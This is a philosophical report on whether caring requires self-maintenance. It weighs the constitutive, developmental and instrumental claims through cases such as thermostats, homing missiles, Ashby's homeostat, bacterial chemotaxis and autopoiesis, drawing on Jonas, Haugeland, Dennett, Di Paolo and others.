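# Whether caring requires self-maintenance: living things, brains and artificial agents

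## What the claim says

Some philosophers, biologists and AI researchers hold that a system can care how things turn out only if it must keep itself in existence. For example, a hungry animal looking for food and a chess program looking for checkmate both change course when something blocks them, and both can fail. But an animal that keeps failing starves to death, while a chess program that loses still has the same code and power supply. On this view, that difference explains why the animal cares about the food and the program does not care about checkmate.

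The view draws heavily on the philosopher Hans Jonas's writing about metabolism and on biological work on autopoiesis, the process by which a system such as a cell continually produces its own parts and boundary. Opponents reply that a machine can pursue outcomes, and perhaps care about them, even if it depends on people for power and maintenance.

### The terms

In this report, "system" means an organism, a machine or a program. A system cares when it is moved to act by how things turn out because the outcome matters to the system itself. This definition leaves open whether caring requires feeling.

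Goal-directedness is less demanding. A system is goal-directed if its behaviour keeps tending towards an outcome despite disturbances, whether or not the outcome matters to the system. LessWrong's *Goal-Directedness*, an entry on a forum about AI and rationality, defines a goal as a state of the world that an agent tries to achieve. Some agents represent that state, compare it with the present one and plan how to reach it. Others have no such representation, but their learned habits still bring the world to a certain state. The usual chess program plans by generating moves and replies, scoring the resulting positions, and picking the move that leads to the best position it can force, with checkmate scoring highest. Either kind of agent can qualify as goal-directed even if someone else maintains it.

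The remaining terms describe ways a system stays as it is, and writers often use them interchangeably. Homeostasis is keeping internal quantities such as temperature or energy within limits. For example, a person shivers in the cold and sweats in the heat, which helps keep her temperature at about 37 °C. Self-maintenance is when a system itself supplies, repairs and rebuilds the parts it depends on, as when skin closes over a cut. A refrigerator has something like homeostasis but no self-maintenance, because it can regulate its temperature but can't repair its compressor.

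Self-stabilisation, the broadest of these notions, is a system's return to its working range through its own activity. The system may stabilise a body, a pattern of behaviour or a goal. A cyclist who recovers from a wobble has stabilised a pattern of movement, and a man who goes back to his diet after a lapse has stabilised a goal. So even if caring involves self-stabilisation, it does not follow that whatever cares must feed and repair itself.

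A system is precarious when it must keep acting to avoid falling apart. A mouse is precarious throughout its life, whereas a boulder is not. A chess program saved on a disk is not precarious either, because it can sit idle for years and still run normally when started.

### Three versions of the claim

"Caring requires self-maintenance" can mean at least two things, and people easily run both together with a further claim about what caring leads to.

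The constitutive claim is that nothing counts as caring unless it belongs to a system that maintains itself. This is a claim about what caring is, so a single case of caring without self-maintenance would refute it.

The developmental claim is that systems come to care only by having had to maintain themselves. The claim is attractive because survival corrects mistakes. Animals whose hunger came at the wrong time, or was easy to ignore, left few descendants, so the hunger that remains is roughly accurate and very hard to override. *Questioning Computationalism*, an essay on whether minds are programs, includes a dialogue between two invented speakers. One argues that natural selection works because survival is a real feedback signal, and that software gets no such signal from the world outside the computer. The other answers that people who give to charity get no direct feedback about the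 results either, but still choose intelligently on indirect evidence. This answer seems right about accuracy, but it does not explain where the donor's concern came from. The donor descends from a very long line of animals that survived, so that concern may itself depend on a history of self-maintenance.

That last remark shows that the developmental claim leaves open whose past counts. A chick that hatches in an incubator, with warmth and food supplied from its first day, has had to do little to stay alive beyond what its own cells do, though its ancestors had to do a great deal. The chick fits the claim well if the history of its lineage counts, but much less well if only its own history does.

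According to the instrumental claim, a system that cares about outcomes has reason to keep itself going so that it can bring them about. This can be true even if caring does not depend on self-maintenance.

Any of these claims can be true while others are false. A woman in intensive care might worry about her daughter while a ventilator breathes for her and a dialysis machine cleans her blood. Her cells still do most of the work of keeping her alive. If future medicine took over the cells' repairs as well, and she went on worrying, the constitutive claim would be false. The developmental claim could still be true, since she came to care in the course of a life spent keeping herself alive.

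If a laboratory assembled an adult dog molecule by molecule, the dog might run straight to its bowl. If it cared about the food in that first minute, the developmental claim would be false, because the dog would have no past and no ancestors. The constitutive claim could still be true, because the dog would breathe, digest and heal from the moment it existed.

If a program on rented servers cares whether parcels arrive but has never maintained anything, the constitutive and developmental claims are both false. The instrumental claim still holds, because the program can't route parcels once someone switches it off. The instrumental claim can also be false while the other two are true. A dying man may want above all to leave his savings to his children. If his treatment is using up those savings, what he cares about gives him a reason to stop it. The instrumental claim is therefore at best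 a generalisation with exceptions.

We would expect things that care to usually protect themselves as well if the constitutive claim were true, but also if staying in existence were merely useful. Observing that they do therefore cannot decide between the two. A better test is a system that plausibly cares and does nothing to keep itself going.

### Necessity and sufficiency

If self-maintenance is necessary for caring, then everything that cares about something maintains itself. If it is sufficient, then everything that maintains itself cares about something. Something that cares without maintaining itself would be a counterexample to necessity, and something that maintains itself without caring would be a counterexample to sufficiency.

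The constitutive claim is that self-maintenance is necessary for caring. The developmental claim is the same, except that M(x) is moved into the past. Neither implies that self-maintenance is sufficient, so a person can hold that only living things care and also that a lawn, which regrows after every mowing, cares about nothing. People still treat the necessary condition as sufficient, and this mistake matters most to anyone who wants to build a caring machine. If self-maintenance is only necessary, an engineer who builds a self-repairing robot has met one condition out of an unknown number.

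The published proposals tend to fall between the two. *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025) contends that features of bodily life such as vulnerability and mortality can help researchers create agents that care for themselves and others. It does not claim that these features are sufficient or necessary for care. In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge work within enactive AI, a programme that models artificial agents on the organisation of living things. They take its central requirement to be a truly intrinsic value function, a measure of better and worse that belongs to the agent and does not come from its programmer. They propose empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later sense. They argue that empowerment grounded in a precarious existence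 lets an agent deal with its surroundings according to what is relevant to it. In their account, then, precariousness produces relevance only in combination with a particular quantity for the agent to increase.

### The main argument

The main argument for the constitutive claim runs as follows.

1. To care about outcomes is for those outcomes to be good or bad for the system itself.
2. Outcomes can be good or bad for a system only if it has something at stake.
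3. A system has something at stake only if its existence depends on its own activity.
4. Therefore only self-maintaining systems care.

The conclusion follows from the premises only if "its own activity" in premise 3 means the work of supplying and repairing oneself. On a broader reading, an airliner in flight is a counterexample. It depends on its own activity, since it comes down if the engines stop, but it repairs none of its parts, so it is precarious without being self-maintaining. Defenders of the argument therefore need to give a reason for the narrower reading.

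Premise 1 would be false if someone could care about something without anything being good or bad for them. Suppose a botanist wants a rare orchid to survive for centuries after her death. Its extinction in 2300 would not harm her in any ordinary sense. A defender of the premise can reply that the orchid's fate matters to the botanist, and that whatever matters to her counts as good or bad for her. This reply defends premise 1 by making it nearly true by definition, but it creates a problem later in the argument, because what is "good for her" in this thin sense has no obvious connection with her survival.

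Premise 2 would be false if things could go well or badly for a being that can lose nothing. An indestructible listener that enjoys one tune and dislikes another is not a clear counterexample, because it can still lose its enjoyment. That gives it a stake, but not a stake in existing. The speaker in *Questioning Computationalism* who defends the importance of biology says that ChatGPT has no reason to care about the real world because it has "no skin in the game". This phrase is ambiguous in the same way, since having skin in the game can mean standing to lose a bet or standing to lose one's life. The argument needs "loss" to mean the same thing in both premises, but premise 2 is plausible if any loss counts, while premise 3 is plausible only if the loss is the loss of one's existence.

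A system would refute premise 3 if it had something at stake even though others secured its existence. Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) defend this possibility in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*. They respond to the argument that only living beings can find intrinsic meaning in things, because only living beings have an intrinsic motive, the need to survive. In their account, an event is important to a system when it helps or hinders the system's goals, given what the system can do and what its environment allows. Survival is only one possible goal. The system must face obstacles, because a system that could always get everything it aimed at would have no concerns. It must also recognise that it has goals.

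They built a program to show how this might come about. The program starts without a concept of goals and receives a record of its own behaviour in a simple world of blocks. The record lists what was true at each moment (for example, that one block was on another) and which action the program took. From this, the program works out what each action requires and changes, which conditions must come before others, and what end state its behaviour could be understood as aiming at. It can then explain any move by what the move contributed to that end state.

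This weakens premise 3 less than it may seem to. The program represents how events bear on a goal, which an ordinary chess program does not do for its own conduct. But Botelho and colleagues allow that the goals may be no more than a way the system has of interpreting itself, and a defender of premise 3 will say that interpreting itself as having goals does not give the system anything at stake. Their direct reply to the survival argument does not settle the matter either. They point out that a bacterium, like a program, only follows rules, with physical forces in place of instructions. This is a good answer to someone who thinks following rules excludes concern, but the defender of premise 3 thinks bacteria differ from programs because a bacterium ceases to exist if it stops. The two sides also disagree about which things have concern. If concern requires recognising one's goals, a bacterium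 presumably has none, while the program that watches itself stack blocks has some.

Premise 3 looks like the weakest of the three, and machines are not the only reason. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held that people become open to loss by caring about things. If he is right, they have something at stake because they care.

### Haugeland's complaint

The American philosopher John Haugeland raised an early version of the worry about AI in his 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language". *Haugeland’s understanding* (Lemelin 2025) quotes him as saying that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." He meant something rather different from premise 3, although the line sounds like it.

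Haugeland asked what it takes to understand a text. To show that an unfamiliar object plays chess, one need only identify its inputs and outputs, find a reliable way of reading them as moves, and invite a sceptic to play it. Understanding ordinary language takes more. A reader of "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet" has to know enough about raincoats to see that the coat was wet and not the tub. Lemelin grants that language models now cope with sentences like this one, which defeated the programs of Haugeland's day. But Haugeland set a further condition. Stories centre on guilt and folly, self-respect and achievement, life and death, and he thought that only a being that cares who it is, as some sort of lasting whole, can care about those things. Machines "at present", he wrote, lack any personality, so nothing can really matter to them.

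He expanded on this in an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006). A scientist gives a damn when she cares whether theory and observation agree and tries to fix the problem when they don't. A deeper kind of responsibility is the readiness to give up the whole theory if it cannot be made to work. More generally, Haugeland meant the ability to distinguish what one has been told to do from what one ought to do, which he described as "standing up and deciding who one is". By then he had dropped the qualifier "at present" and was quite confident that computational machines are incapable of this.

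None of this concerns metabolism. Lemelin explains that when Haugeland writes about death, he means the collapse of a way of making sense of the world, such as a scientist's discipline, and not the end of an organism. Pedersen, in *Giving a Damn*, a review of a 2017 collection of essays on Haugeland, reports a similar reading by the philosopher Joseph Rouse. Animals may desire what benefits them, which Rouse calls "narcissistic intentionality", but the human capacity that interested Haugeland is a love that leaves one open to being changed by its object. Neither the hungry animal nor the chess program meets that standard. Haugeland's view therefore supports premise 2 but is harder to cite in support of premise 3. He thought that nothing matters to a system with nothing at stake, but he took the stake to be who one is, which an animal does not have to settle before it hunts for food.

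### Caring and consciousness

Whether a machine could care is, at least to begin with, a different question from whether it could be conscious. A parent who notices that her children are in the room knows they are there and also feels something. Botelho and colleagues call a system's concerns "cold" if it registers the importance of events to itself without any sensation, and "phenomenal" if it feels that importance. They claim only cold concerns for their program.

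The word "care" also has a third sense, as in "health care", which can cause confusion here. In *Care is in the Air*, Meacham and Studley ask whether artificial medical carers can care. They say the usual answer is "no" because people believe care requires inner emotional states. They argue that a machine may create an environment of care through expressive movement, whatever its inner states. They may well be right about patients and nurses. But a robot could comfort a patient in this way without the patient's recovery mattering to the robot, so their argument does not affect the constitutive claim.

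Some people will insist that nothing can matter to a system that feels nothing. If they are right, caring requires consciousness, and a lawn that regrows without feeling anything does not care about its grass. That would still leave open whether a system that does feel must also keep itself alive in order to care.

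## Thermostats, homing missiles and Ashby's homeostat

A thermostat is about the simplest machine that people describe as having a goal. Suppose one controls a gas heater and someone has set it to 20 °C. This is its setpoint, the temperature towards which it steers the room. A small capsule inside the thermostat swells when warm and shrinks when cold. If a draught cools the room to 18 °C, the capsule shrinks and moves a lever that opens the gas tap, so the flame grows and the room warms up. The capsule then swells and pushes the lever back, so the flame gets smaller as the room approaches 20 °C.

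Engineers call this negative feedback, because the effects of a change travel round a loop and counteract the change. In *Design for a Brain*, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1952) lists six links in such a loop, starting with the capsule's response to heat and ending with the flame's effect on the capsule. He points out that stability is a property of the whole loop, not of any single part. If a fitter installs the lever backwards, every part works as well as before, but the tap now closes when the room is cold, and the room gets colder.

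### Purpose as feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell reached it. *The Birth of Cybernetics* (Pickering) traces the best-known definition of purpose in terms of feedback to this work. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) builds up the definition in steps.

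"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, so a thrown stone behaves only passively. Active behaviour is purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed towards a "final condition", in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to some other object or event. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if it is controlled by negative feedback, so that the object's course is continually corrected according to its remaining distance from the goal.

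A clock fails the test for purpose because its hands move in an orderly way but not toward any final condition. A gun also fails, because the goal belongs to the person aiming it, who could also fire at random. But a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is "intrinsically purposeful". Animals use feedback to guide some actions but not others. A snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct its movement on the way, whereas a cat chasing a mouse adjusts as it runs and even heads for where the mouse will be.

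The 1943 definition requires purposeful behaviour to be active, which usefully excludes things like pendulums. A pendulum returns to the centre from either side, and Ashby remarks that a medieval scientist would have said it "seeks the centre", but its energy comes from whoever pushed it. The phrase "one can interpret it" is less satisfactory, because it leaves unclear who does the interpreting and what would make them wrong. Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that their definition of purpose is vague, to the point of being "operationally largely meaningless", but keep it because they find the concept useful.

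### The homing missile

A heat-seeking missile works on the same principle as the torpedo. In the simplest design, a sensor measures the angle between the missile's nose and the hot exhaust of a plane, and the fins turn the missile to reduce that angle. If the plane swerves, the angle grows and the fins correct for it. The missile explodes when it reaches the plane.

The missile is therefore goal-directed even though it does not maintain itself and is destroyed when it reaches its goal. The 1943 definition does not require an object to outlast its final condition. On this understanding of goals, self-maintaining things are not the only things that can pursue them.

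The constitutive claim is about caring, however, so the missile refutes it only if the missile cares. *The Teleological Mechanism*, an online post about the 1943 paper, in effect says that it does. The post says that a system cares if it uses its own power to bring the world into a particular state it is aiming at, and it counts plants, bacteria, AI and many types of machine as systems that care. This use of "care" makes the constitutive claim false, but it only renames what the 1943 paper calls teleological behaviour and gives no reason to think that hitting the plane matters to the missile.

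There is some reason to think that a homing missile has nothing at stake in hitting its target. It is destroyed even if it misses, because it runs out of fuel and crashes, whereas a hungry animal starves only if it keeps failing to find food. The missile doesn't support the instrumental claim either. It has to stay intact until it reaches the plane, but surviving the impact would not serve its goal and might mean that the warhead had failed.

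### Ashby's homeostat

Ashby wanted to explain how animals learn. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may sniff at it, dab it with a paw or walk almost into it. An experienced cat sits where it is warm but not scorched, and moves back if the fire flares up. Ashby calls behaviour adaptive if it keeps an animal's essential variables, such as skin temperature and blood sugar, within physiological limits. For blood sugar, he gives limits of about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. The kitten is not born with the right connections between its senses and muscles, and nobody installs them, so Ashby needed a mechanism that could find them unaided.

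Ashby built a machine called the homeostat, which, according to Time's *The Thinking Machine*, "looks like four storage batteries set in a square". He thought it was the closest thing to a synthetic human brain that anyone had designed so far. Each of its four units has a pivoted magnet and sends the other three units a current proportional to how far the magnet has turned from its central position. Those currents turn the other magnets, so every magnet affects all the others and, through them, itself. Each connection has a strength, and a direction that determines whether one magnet pushes another the same way or the opposite way. With some combinations of strengths and directions, the magnets come to rest at the centre and return there after a push, while with others they swing away from it faster and faster.

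The magnets' positions represent the essential variables, and the limit is about 45 degrees from the centre. When a magnet crosses the limit, a relay starts a stepping switch in its unit. Each step gives the unit's incoming connections new settings, which Ashby took from a published table of random numbers. The switch keeps stepping until the magnet comes back within the limit. Each of the four switches has 25 positions, so there are 390,625 combinations. Ashby calls a system ultrastable if it rejects unstable arrangements in this way and keeps the first stable one it reaches.

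In one run, Ashby connected three units in a ring. When an operator pushed the first magnet down, the second and then the third followed, and the third pushed the first back up. The operator then reversed the connection from the second unit to the third. Now when the first magnet moved down, the ring pushed it further down, and the magnets kept moving away from the centre until the switch began to step. It stopped at a setting that reversed the connection from the first unit to the second, which compensated for the operator's change.

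| Stage | Unit 1 pushes unit 2 | Unit 2 pushes unit 3 | Unit 3 pushes unit 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | the same way | the same way | the opposite way | the ring corrects a push |
| After the operator's change | the same way | the opposite way | the opposite way | the ring amplifies a push |
| After the reset | the opposite way | the opposite way | the opposite way | the ring corrects a push |

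The machine tries new settings until one works, without calculating which connection to reverse. In a simpler run with a single unit, the first new setting happened to work after one reversal, but after the next reversal three settings failed before the fourth succeeded. According to Complexity Digest's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022), Ashby thought the homeostat's novelty came purely from the randomisation, not from any inner tendency to change.

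Still, the machine could cope with problems its maker had not foreseen. After finishing it, Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. This made the system unstable, and it stepped through settings until it found one that worked with the fibre in place. Removing the fibre made the system unstable again. Ashby contrasts the homeostat with an ordinary autopilot. If a mechanic connects the autopilot to the ailerons in reverse, it will make every roll worse until the plane crashes, but a homeostat connected the same way would keep changing its settings until it levelled the plane.

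The homeostat stabilises itself but does not maintain itself, since people supply its electricity and replace its valves. A cat dies if its blood sugar falls far enough, whereas a homeostat only closes a relay when its magnet passes 45 degrees. Ashby likens the process to natural selection, with unstable patterns of behaviour in place of the animals that leave no young. But the homeostat loses only a setting each time, so it has never had to keep itself in existence in the way the developmental claim requires.

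Few people would say that the homeostat cares where its magnets point. If they are right, self-stabilisation is not sufficient for caring. The constitutive claim remains open, because the homeostat lacks what the claim says caring requires. But the homeostat also has no feelings and no memory of the settings that worked before, and we can't tell from this one machine which absence explains why it doesn't care. Researchers have since built simulated agents that have setpoints and can also learn, so at least one of these absences doesn't apply to them.

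### Borrowed goals

One common explanation is that these machines have no goals of their own. People set the thermostat to 20 °C because they want to be warm, and if it breaks, they are the ones who get cold. Ashby's own examples fit this explanation well. He says a car's springs and roof keep essential variables within limits, but the variables he names are the stress on the passenger's bones and the dryness of the passenger's skin, and none belong to the car.

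Philosophers make a similar argument about thought. Intentionality is the capacity of a mental state to be about something, as a belief can be about milk. Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, describes the argument that human intentionality is intrinsic while a computer's is derived from its programmer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that human intentionality is derived too. Dennett (1994), in *Postscript, 1994*, defends the suggestion that people are, in the biologist Richard Dawkins's phrase, "survival machines" for their genes. He complains that philosophers dismissed this suggestion as too radical even though the biology behind it is uncontroversial.

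If human goals are derived and humans still care, then having derived goals does not prevent a system from caring. But human goals may not be derived in the same way as a thermostat's. A thermostat's owner wants the room to be warm, while genes don't want anything, so it is odd to say that people borrowed their goals from their genes.

The argument from borrowed goals has another weakness that doesn't depend on genes. A girl may start the violin only because her parents insist, and later care a great deal about playing well. The goal came from her parents and became hers. So the fact that an engineer gave the missile its goal can't be the whole reason the goal isn't its own.

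This view fits premise 1 of the main argument, that caring about an outcome means the outcome is good or bad for the system itself. A miss is bad for the people who fired the missile but not for the missile, so the missile doesn't care. But the view gives little support to the later claim that having a stake requires self-maintenance. A robot that guarded a warehouse and repaired its own joints would still have a borrowed goal, just as the thermostat does.

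### The intentional stance

Dennett also offers a general account of having goals, based on a way of predicting behaviour that he calls the intentional stance (*True Believers*, 1981). You treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its position and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals. Dennett says that if the stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in enough detail, the system really has beliefs and desires, because having them is nothing more than being predictable in this way.

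One objection is that this would count everything as wanting something, even a lectern, which behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay where it is. Dennett answers that we learn nothing new about the lectern by adopting the stance, but that it is often the only practical way to predict people, animals and chess computers. He adds that whether the stance works is an objective fact, even though we are free to adopt it or not.

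The intentional stance works fairly well for the missile. If you suppose the missile wants to hit the plane and believes the plane is wherever the heat is, you can predict that a burning flare will divert it. If you suppose it also wants to survive, your predictions get worse, because you will expect it to turn away at the last moment. The stance therefore attributes to the missile a goal that does not include its own survival.

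*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sensations, and no single chemical mechanism covers just those cases. Saying that the animal wants food identifies something they have in common that a physiologist would miss. The thermostat does badly by this standard, because one mechanism explains every occasion on which it turns up the heat.

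Dennett allows for a difference of this kind but treats it as one of degree. A simple thermostat's control mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so it hardly has beliefs about heat. He imagines adding an eye that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. As these accumulate, it becomes harder to find another job the device could do, and at some point we should say that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

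Dennett was writing about belief and desire, and he did not claim that even the improved thermostat would care whether the room was warm. (He later gave more weight to brains being made of living cells.) If we extend his account to caring, "good for the system" can mean little more than "helpful to the goal that best predicts what the system does". In that sense a hit is good for the missile and a miss is bad for it, so premise 1 no longer excludes the missile. Since the missile doesn't maintain itself, premise 2 or premise 3 must then be false.

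A defender of the argument can reply that "good for the system itself" means more than this. That seems right about how most people use the phrase, and it is why the missile is a poor example of caring. But the defender then has to say what else the phrase means. The answer can't simply be self-maintenance, because the argument is supposed to establish that caring requires self-maintenance.

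## A bacterium swimming towards food

A bacterium that reaches sugar uses it to stay alive, whereas a missile does not benefit from hitting a plane. People who think caring requires self-maintenance therefore often use the bacterium as an example. They need a fuller sense of "good for the system itself" than the intentional stance provides, and a living cell seems to supply one.

### Finding the sugar

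*Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, swims by spinning several thin filaments called flagella. When they all turn the same way, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When one or more reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, then sets off in a new, largely random direction.

The cell is too small to detect a difference in sugar between its front and back, so it compares concentrations over time. Its receptors react at once to a change in concentration and then slowly return to their resting activity. Their activity therefore reflects whether there is more sugar now than a short while ago. According to Antikythera's *Survival*, the biophysicist Howard Berg and colleagues showed in the 1970s that bacteria can reach food simply by tumbling less often when the concentration is rising and more often when it is falling.

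Suppose the sugar lies to the east. After a tumble the cell is about as likely to head west as east, but its runs east are longer. If runs east average 30 micrometres and runs west average 20, a cell that makes one run each way ends up, on average, 10 micrometres closer to the sugar. Biologists call this behaviour chemotaxis.

The cell breaks the sugar down and uses the energy to pump protons out through its membrane. The protons flow back in through the motors at the base of the flagella, which makes the flagella turn. The sugar also provides energy and carbon for new membrane, enzymes, receptors and flagella, so swimming helps the cell get what it needs to keep swimming. A gas heater uses fuel too, but the gas doesn't repair the heater or its thermostat.

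### Metabolism and need

Hans Jonas thought that metabolism explains why living things have needs. A stone continues to exist by keeping the same matter, but a bacterium has to keep replacing its matter, and it can remain the same bacterium after replacing most of its molecules. It is free in that it doesn't depend on any particular molecules, but it always needs new ones. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom". He also used this idea to argue against the cybernetic account of purpose. A feedback machine exists whether it is on or off, he argued, while an organism exists only as long as it stays active, so only the organism has a concern in existing.

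The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described this kind of organisation more exactly. *Patterns of Life* (Varela, 1997) defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes that make and break down components. The components must keep regenerating the network that produces them and make the system a distinct unit in its surroundings. In a bacterium, enzymes help to make the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together so they can keep working.

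In 1974, Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe simulated a very simple system of this kind on a grid. A catalyst turned raw particles into links, and the links joined into a chain that could close into a loop around the catalyst. Raw particles passed easily through the chain, links rarely did, and the catalyst could not. New links therefore collected inside the loop and could fill the gap when a piece of the chain decayed.

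Varela also claims that such a system gives its surroundings a significance they did not have before. He writes that "there is no food significance in sucrose" until a bacterium swims up the sugar gradient and uses the molecule to keep itself going. He distinguishes the bacterium's environment, which a chemist can describe without mentioning the bacterium, from its world, in which some molecules are relevant and others are not. A rock in the same water has only an environment. In *Making meaning matter with irruption theory*, Froese, Karelin and Ikegami similarly say that a bacterium encounters glucose as an "object worth pursuing", and they deny that the chemistry of glucose can fully account for this.

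These ideas give the constitutive claim its strongest form. Sugar is good for the bacterium, in a way that nothing is good for the missile, because the bacterium exists only by doing things like taking in sugar. This is true even if nobody wants the bacterium to survive or decides what counts as success.

*E. coli* also swims towards certain molecules that it can't digest but that fit the same receptors as nutrients. We can predict this well from the intentional stance by supposing that the bacterium wants more of whatever stimulates those receptors. The swim achieves that goal but doesn't help the cell survive, so we can also call it a mistake. "Good for the bacterium" therefore means something different from "helpful to the goal that best predicts what it does", and premise 1 of the main argument requires this distinction.

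The same example raises doubt about whether the bacterium cares, because the cell seems to act on a chemical signal that usually accompanies food, whether or not food is there. But people enjoy artificial sweeteners, and nobody concludes from this that people don't care about food. If the bacterium doesn't care, then self-maintenance is not sufficient for caring, though it could still be necessary.

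### Better and worse

Di Paolo (2005) objected in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* that autopoiesis (self-production) alone can't explain why more sugar is better than less, because a system either produces itself or doesn't.

For example, suppose a cell dies when its energy store reaches zero. One cell has 20 units and is losing 2 a minute, so it will die in ten minutes. Another has 10 units and is gaining 2 a minute. Both cells are producing themselves, so the definition of autopoiesis fits them equally well, yet the first is in more danger. The first cell could even satisfy the definition until it died without doing anything about its falling store.

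Di Paolo therefore added another condition, adaptivity. An adaptive system distinguishes changes that take it towards the limits of its viability from changes that take it away from them. When it is close enough to a limit, it acts to stop or reverse the changes that would carry it over. The first cell would be adaptive if it responded to its falling store by swimming to look for sugar. Ashby's homeostat does less, because it changes its settings only after a magnet has crossed the limit, by which point a cell would be dead.

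Thompson (2011), a philosopher who shares Varela's approach, accepts the amendment. In his view, bacteria swim up a sugar gradient because more food is better for them than less, but self-production alone doesn't give them this standard. They must also monitor and regulate their self-production.

Ordinary chemotaxis may not meet this condition. The receptors respond to molecules outside the cell rather than to the energy store inside it, so the cell can swim towards substances it can't digest. Bacteria can also steer by the rate of their own metabolism and move to where it runs best, which is closer to what Di Paolo described.

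Adding adaptivity to the constitutive claim makes regulation, as well as self-production, a requirement for caring. A thermostat also regulates, so the claim depends on the idea that regulation gives a system a stake only when it protects the system's own existence.

### What the parts are for

The organisational account of norms applies the same reasoning to an organism's parts. A part's function is what it contributes to the whole that maintains it. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, use the heart as an example. Its function is to pump blood because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body depend on the pumping, and the heart depends on them. The heart also makes a thumping noise, but nothing else in the body depends on that, so thumping is not its function. The account also sets standards for how fast a part should work. A heart that beats too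 slowly during a sprint is failing, because the muscles need more oxygen than it delivers. The account bases these functions and standards on how the body works now, whereas a rival account bases them on what natural selection favoured in the past.

On this view, a jammed flagellum is defective because the cell that builds it may starve without a working one. A missile's fins can also jam, but working fins don't help maintain the missile, so jammed fins are defective only by the standards of the people who want to hit the plane.

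Barandiaran and Rama extend the account from organs to behaviour, starting with habits. Each performance of a habit strengthens the connections in nerves and muscles that make the next performance likely, much as a stream deepens the channel that guides it. They compare a single habit to a parasite. But when many habits depend on one another, each can help or harm the whole network, much as food or poison helps or harms a cell.

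Barandiaran and Rama then set out what an agent must do for its behaviour to have a goal. It must begin an action in relation to the goal, adjust the action or try another means if something gets in the way, and end the action appropriately, for instance by recognising that it has succeeded or by giving up when it makes sense to. They apply these conditions to infants who have repeatedly found a toy in one place and then watch someone hide it in another. The infants often reach for the first place again. Barandiaran and Rama hold that the infants do have a goal, but go wrong because their goals and practised movements are badly coordinated.

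A bacterium would probably fail the condition on endings, since it keeps running and tumbling after it reaches the sugar. Barandiaran and Rama can accept this, because they trace norms of this kind to animals with nervous systems. It is more of a problem for the constitutive claim, because a network of habits can stabilise itself without feeding or repairing the body. A smoker's habit, for example, can keep itself going while it damages his lungs. If a network like this is enough for things to matter, they could also matter to a robot that people charge and repair. The claim's defenders can answer that in animals the network depends on a living body and helps to maintain it, but they would then have to show that habits matter only because of that connection.

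### Goals from outside

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, uses autopoiesis to argue that algorithms have no goals of their own, only goals imposed from outside. An organism's first goal is to go on existing, and "nobody told it to do so". (Jaeger treats creatures that sacrifice themselves as exceptions, most of which evolution can explain.) By contrast, people give an algorithm its instructions, objectives, data and computing environment. Jaeger thinks this holds even for a language model trained without explicit labels, because people still set it the task of completing text.

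The girl whose parents made her learn the violin shows that a goal can come from outside and still become one's own. Two more examples suggest that Jaeger's argument doesn't depend on where goals come from. Suppose biologists design a bacterium to seek out and digest spilled oil. They choose its goal as deliberately as a programmer would, but the bacterium builds and repairs itself from the oil, so by Jaeger's standard it should count as an agent. Now suppose that copying errors in a neglected computer produce a program that fills every free disk with copies of one picture. Nobody gave the program that goal, but it doesn't manufacture itself, so Jaeger would still deny that it is an agent. He could object that the program depends on a computer that people built, but a gut bacterium also depends on a gut it didn't build.

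The deciding factor in both examples is whether the system manufactures itself, regardless of where its goal came from. The step about imposed goals therefore adds little to the argument, which rests on the constitutive claim. The bacterium alone can't establish that claim. Even if it has goals because it maintains itself, other systems may have goals for some other reason.

Jaeger also says that an algorithm, unlike a living thing, spends no energy to persist, so people can store it and reload it indefinitely. Laboratories do something similar with *E. coli*, freezing it for years and then thawing it to swim and feed again. The contrast therefore holds for active cells but not for frozen ones, since a thawed cell must keep working or die, while a reloaded program can sit idle indefinitely.

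### Measuring what information is worth to a cell

The widths of a tree's rings vary with past rainfall and so carry information about it, even if the tree has no use for that information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, count information that a system has about its surroundings as meaningful to the system only if the system needs it to maintain its own existence. To test this, they imagine scrambling the information by breaking the correlation between the system's state and its surroundings, then work out how much the system's viability falls.

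Suppose food is equally likely to be on a cell's left or right. The cell's internal state determines which way it swims, and at the start this state always matches the side with the food. A cell survives with probability 0.9 if its state matches and 0.1 if it doesn't. We then scramble the information by giving each cell the internal state of another cell chosen at random, so that its state matches only half the time.

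| | Chance of a match | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Information intact | 1 | 0.9 |
| Information scrambled | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 |

The information is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 to the cell. A mutant that always swam away from food would survive with probability 0.1 if we left its information intact and 0.5 if we scrambled it, so its information would be worth −0.4. Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat negative values like this as cases where a system misrepresents the world.

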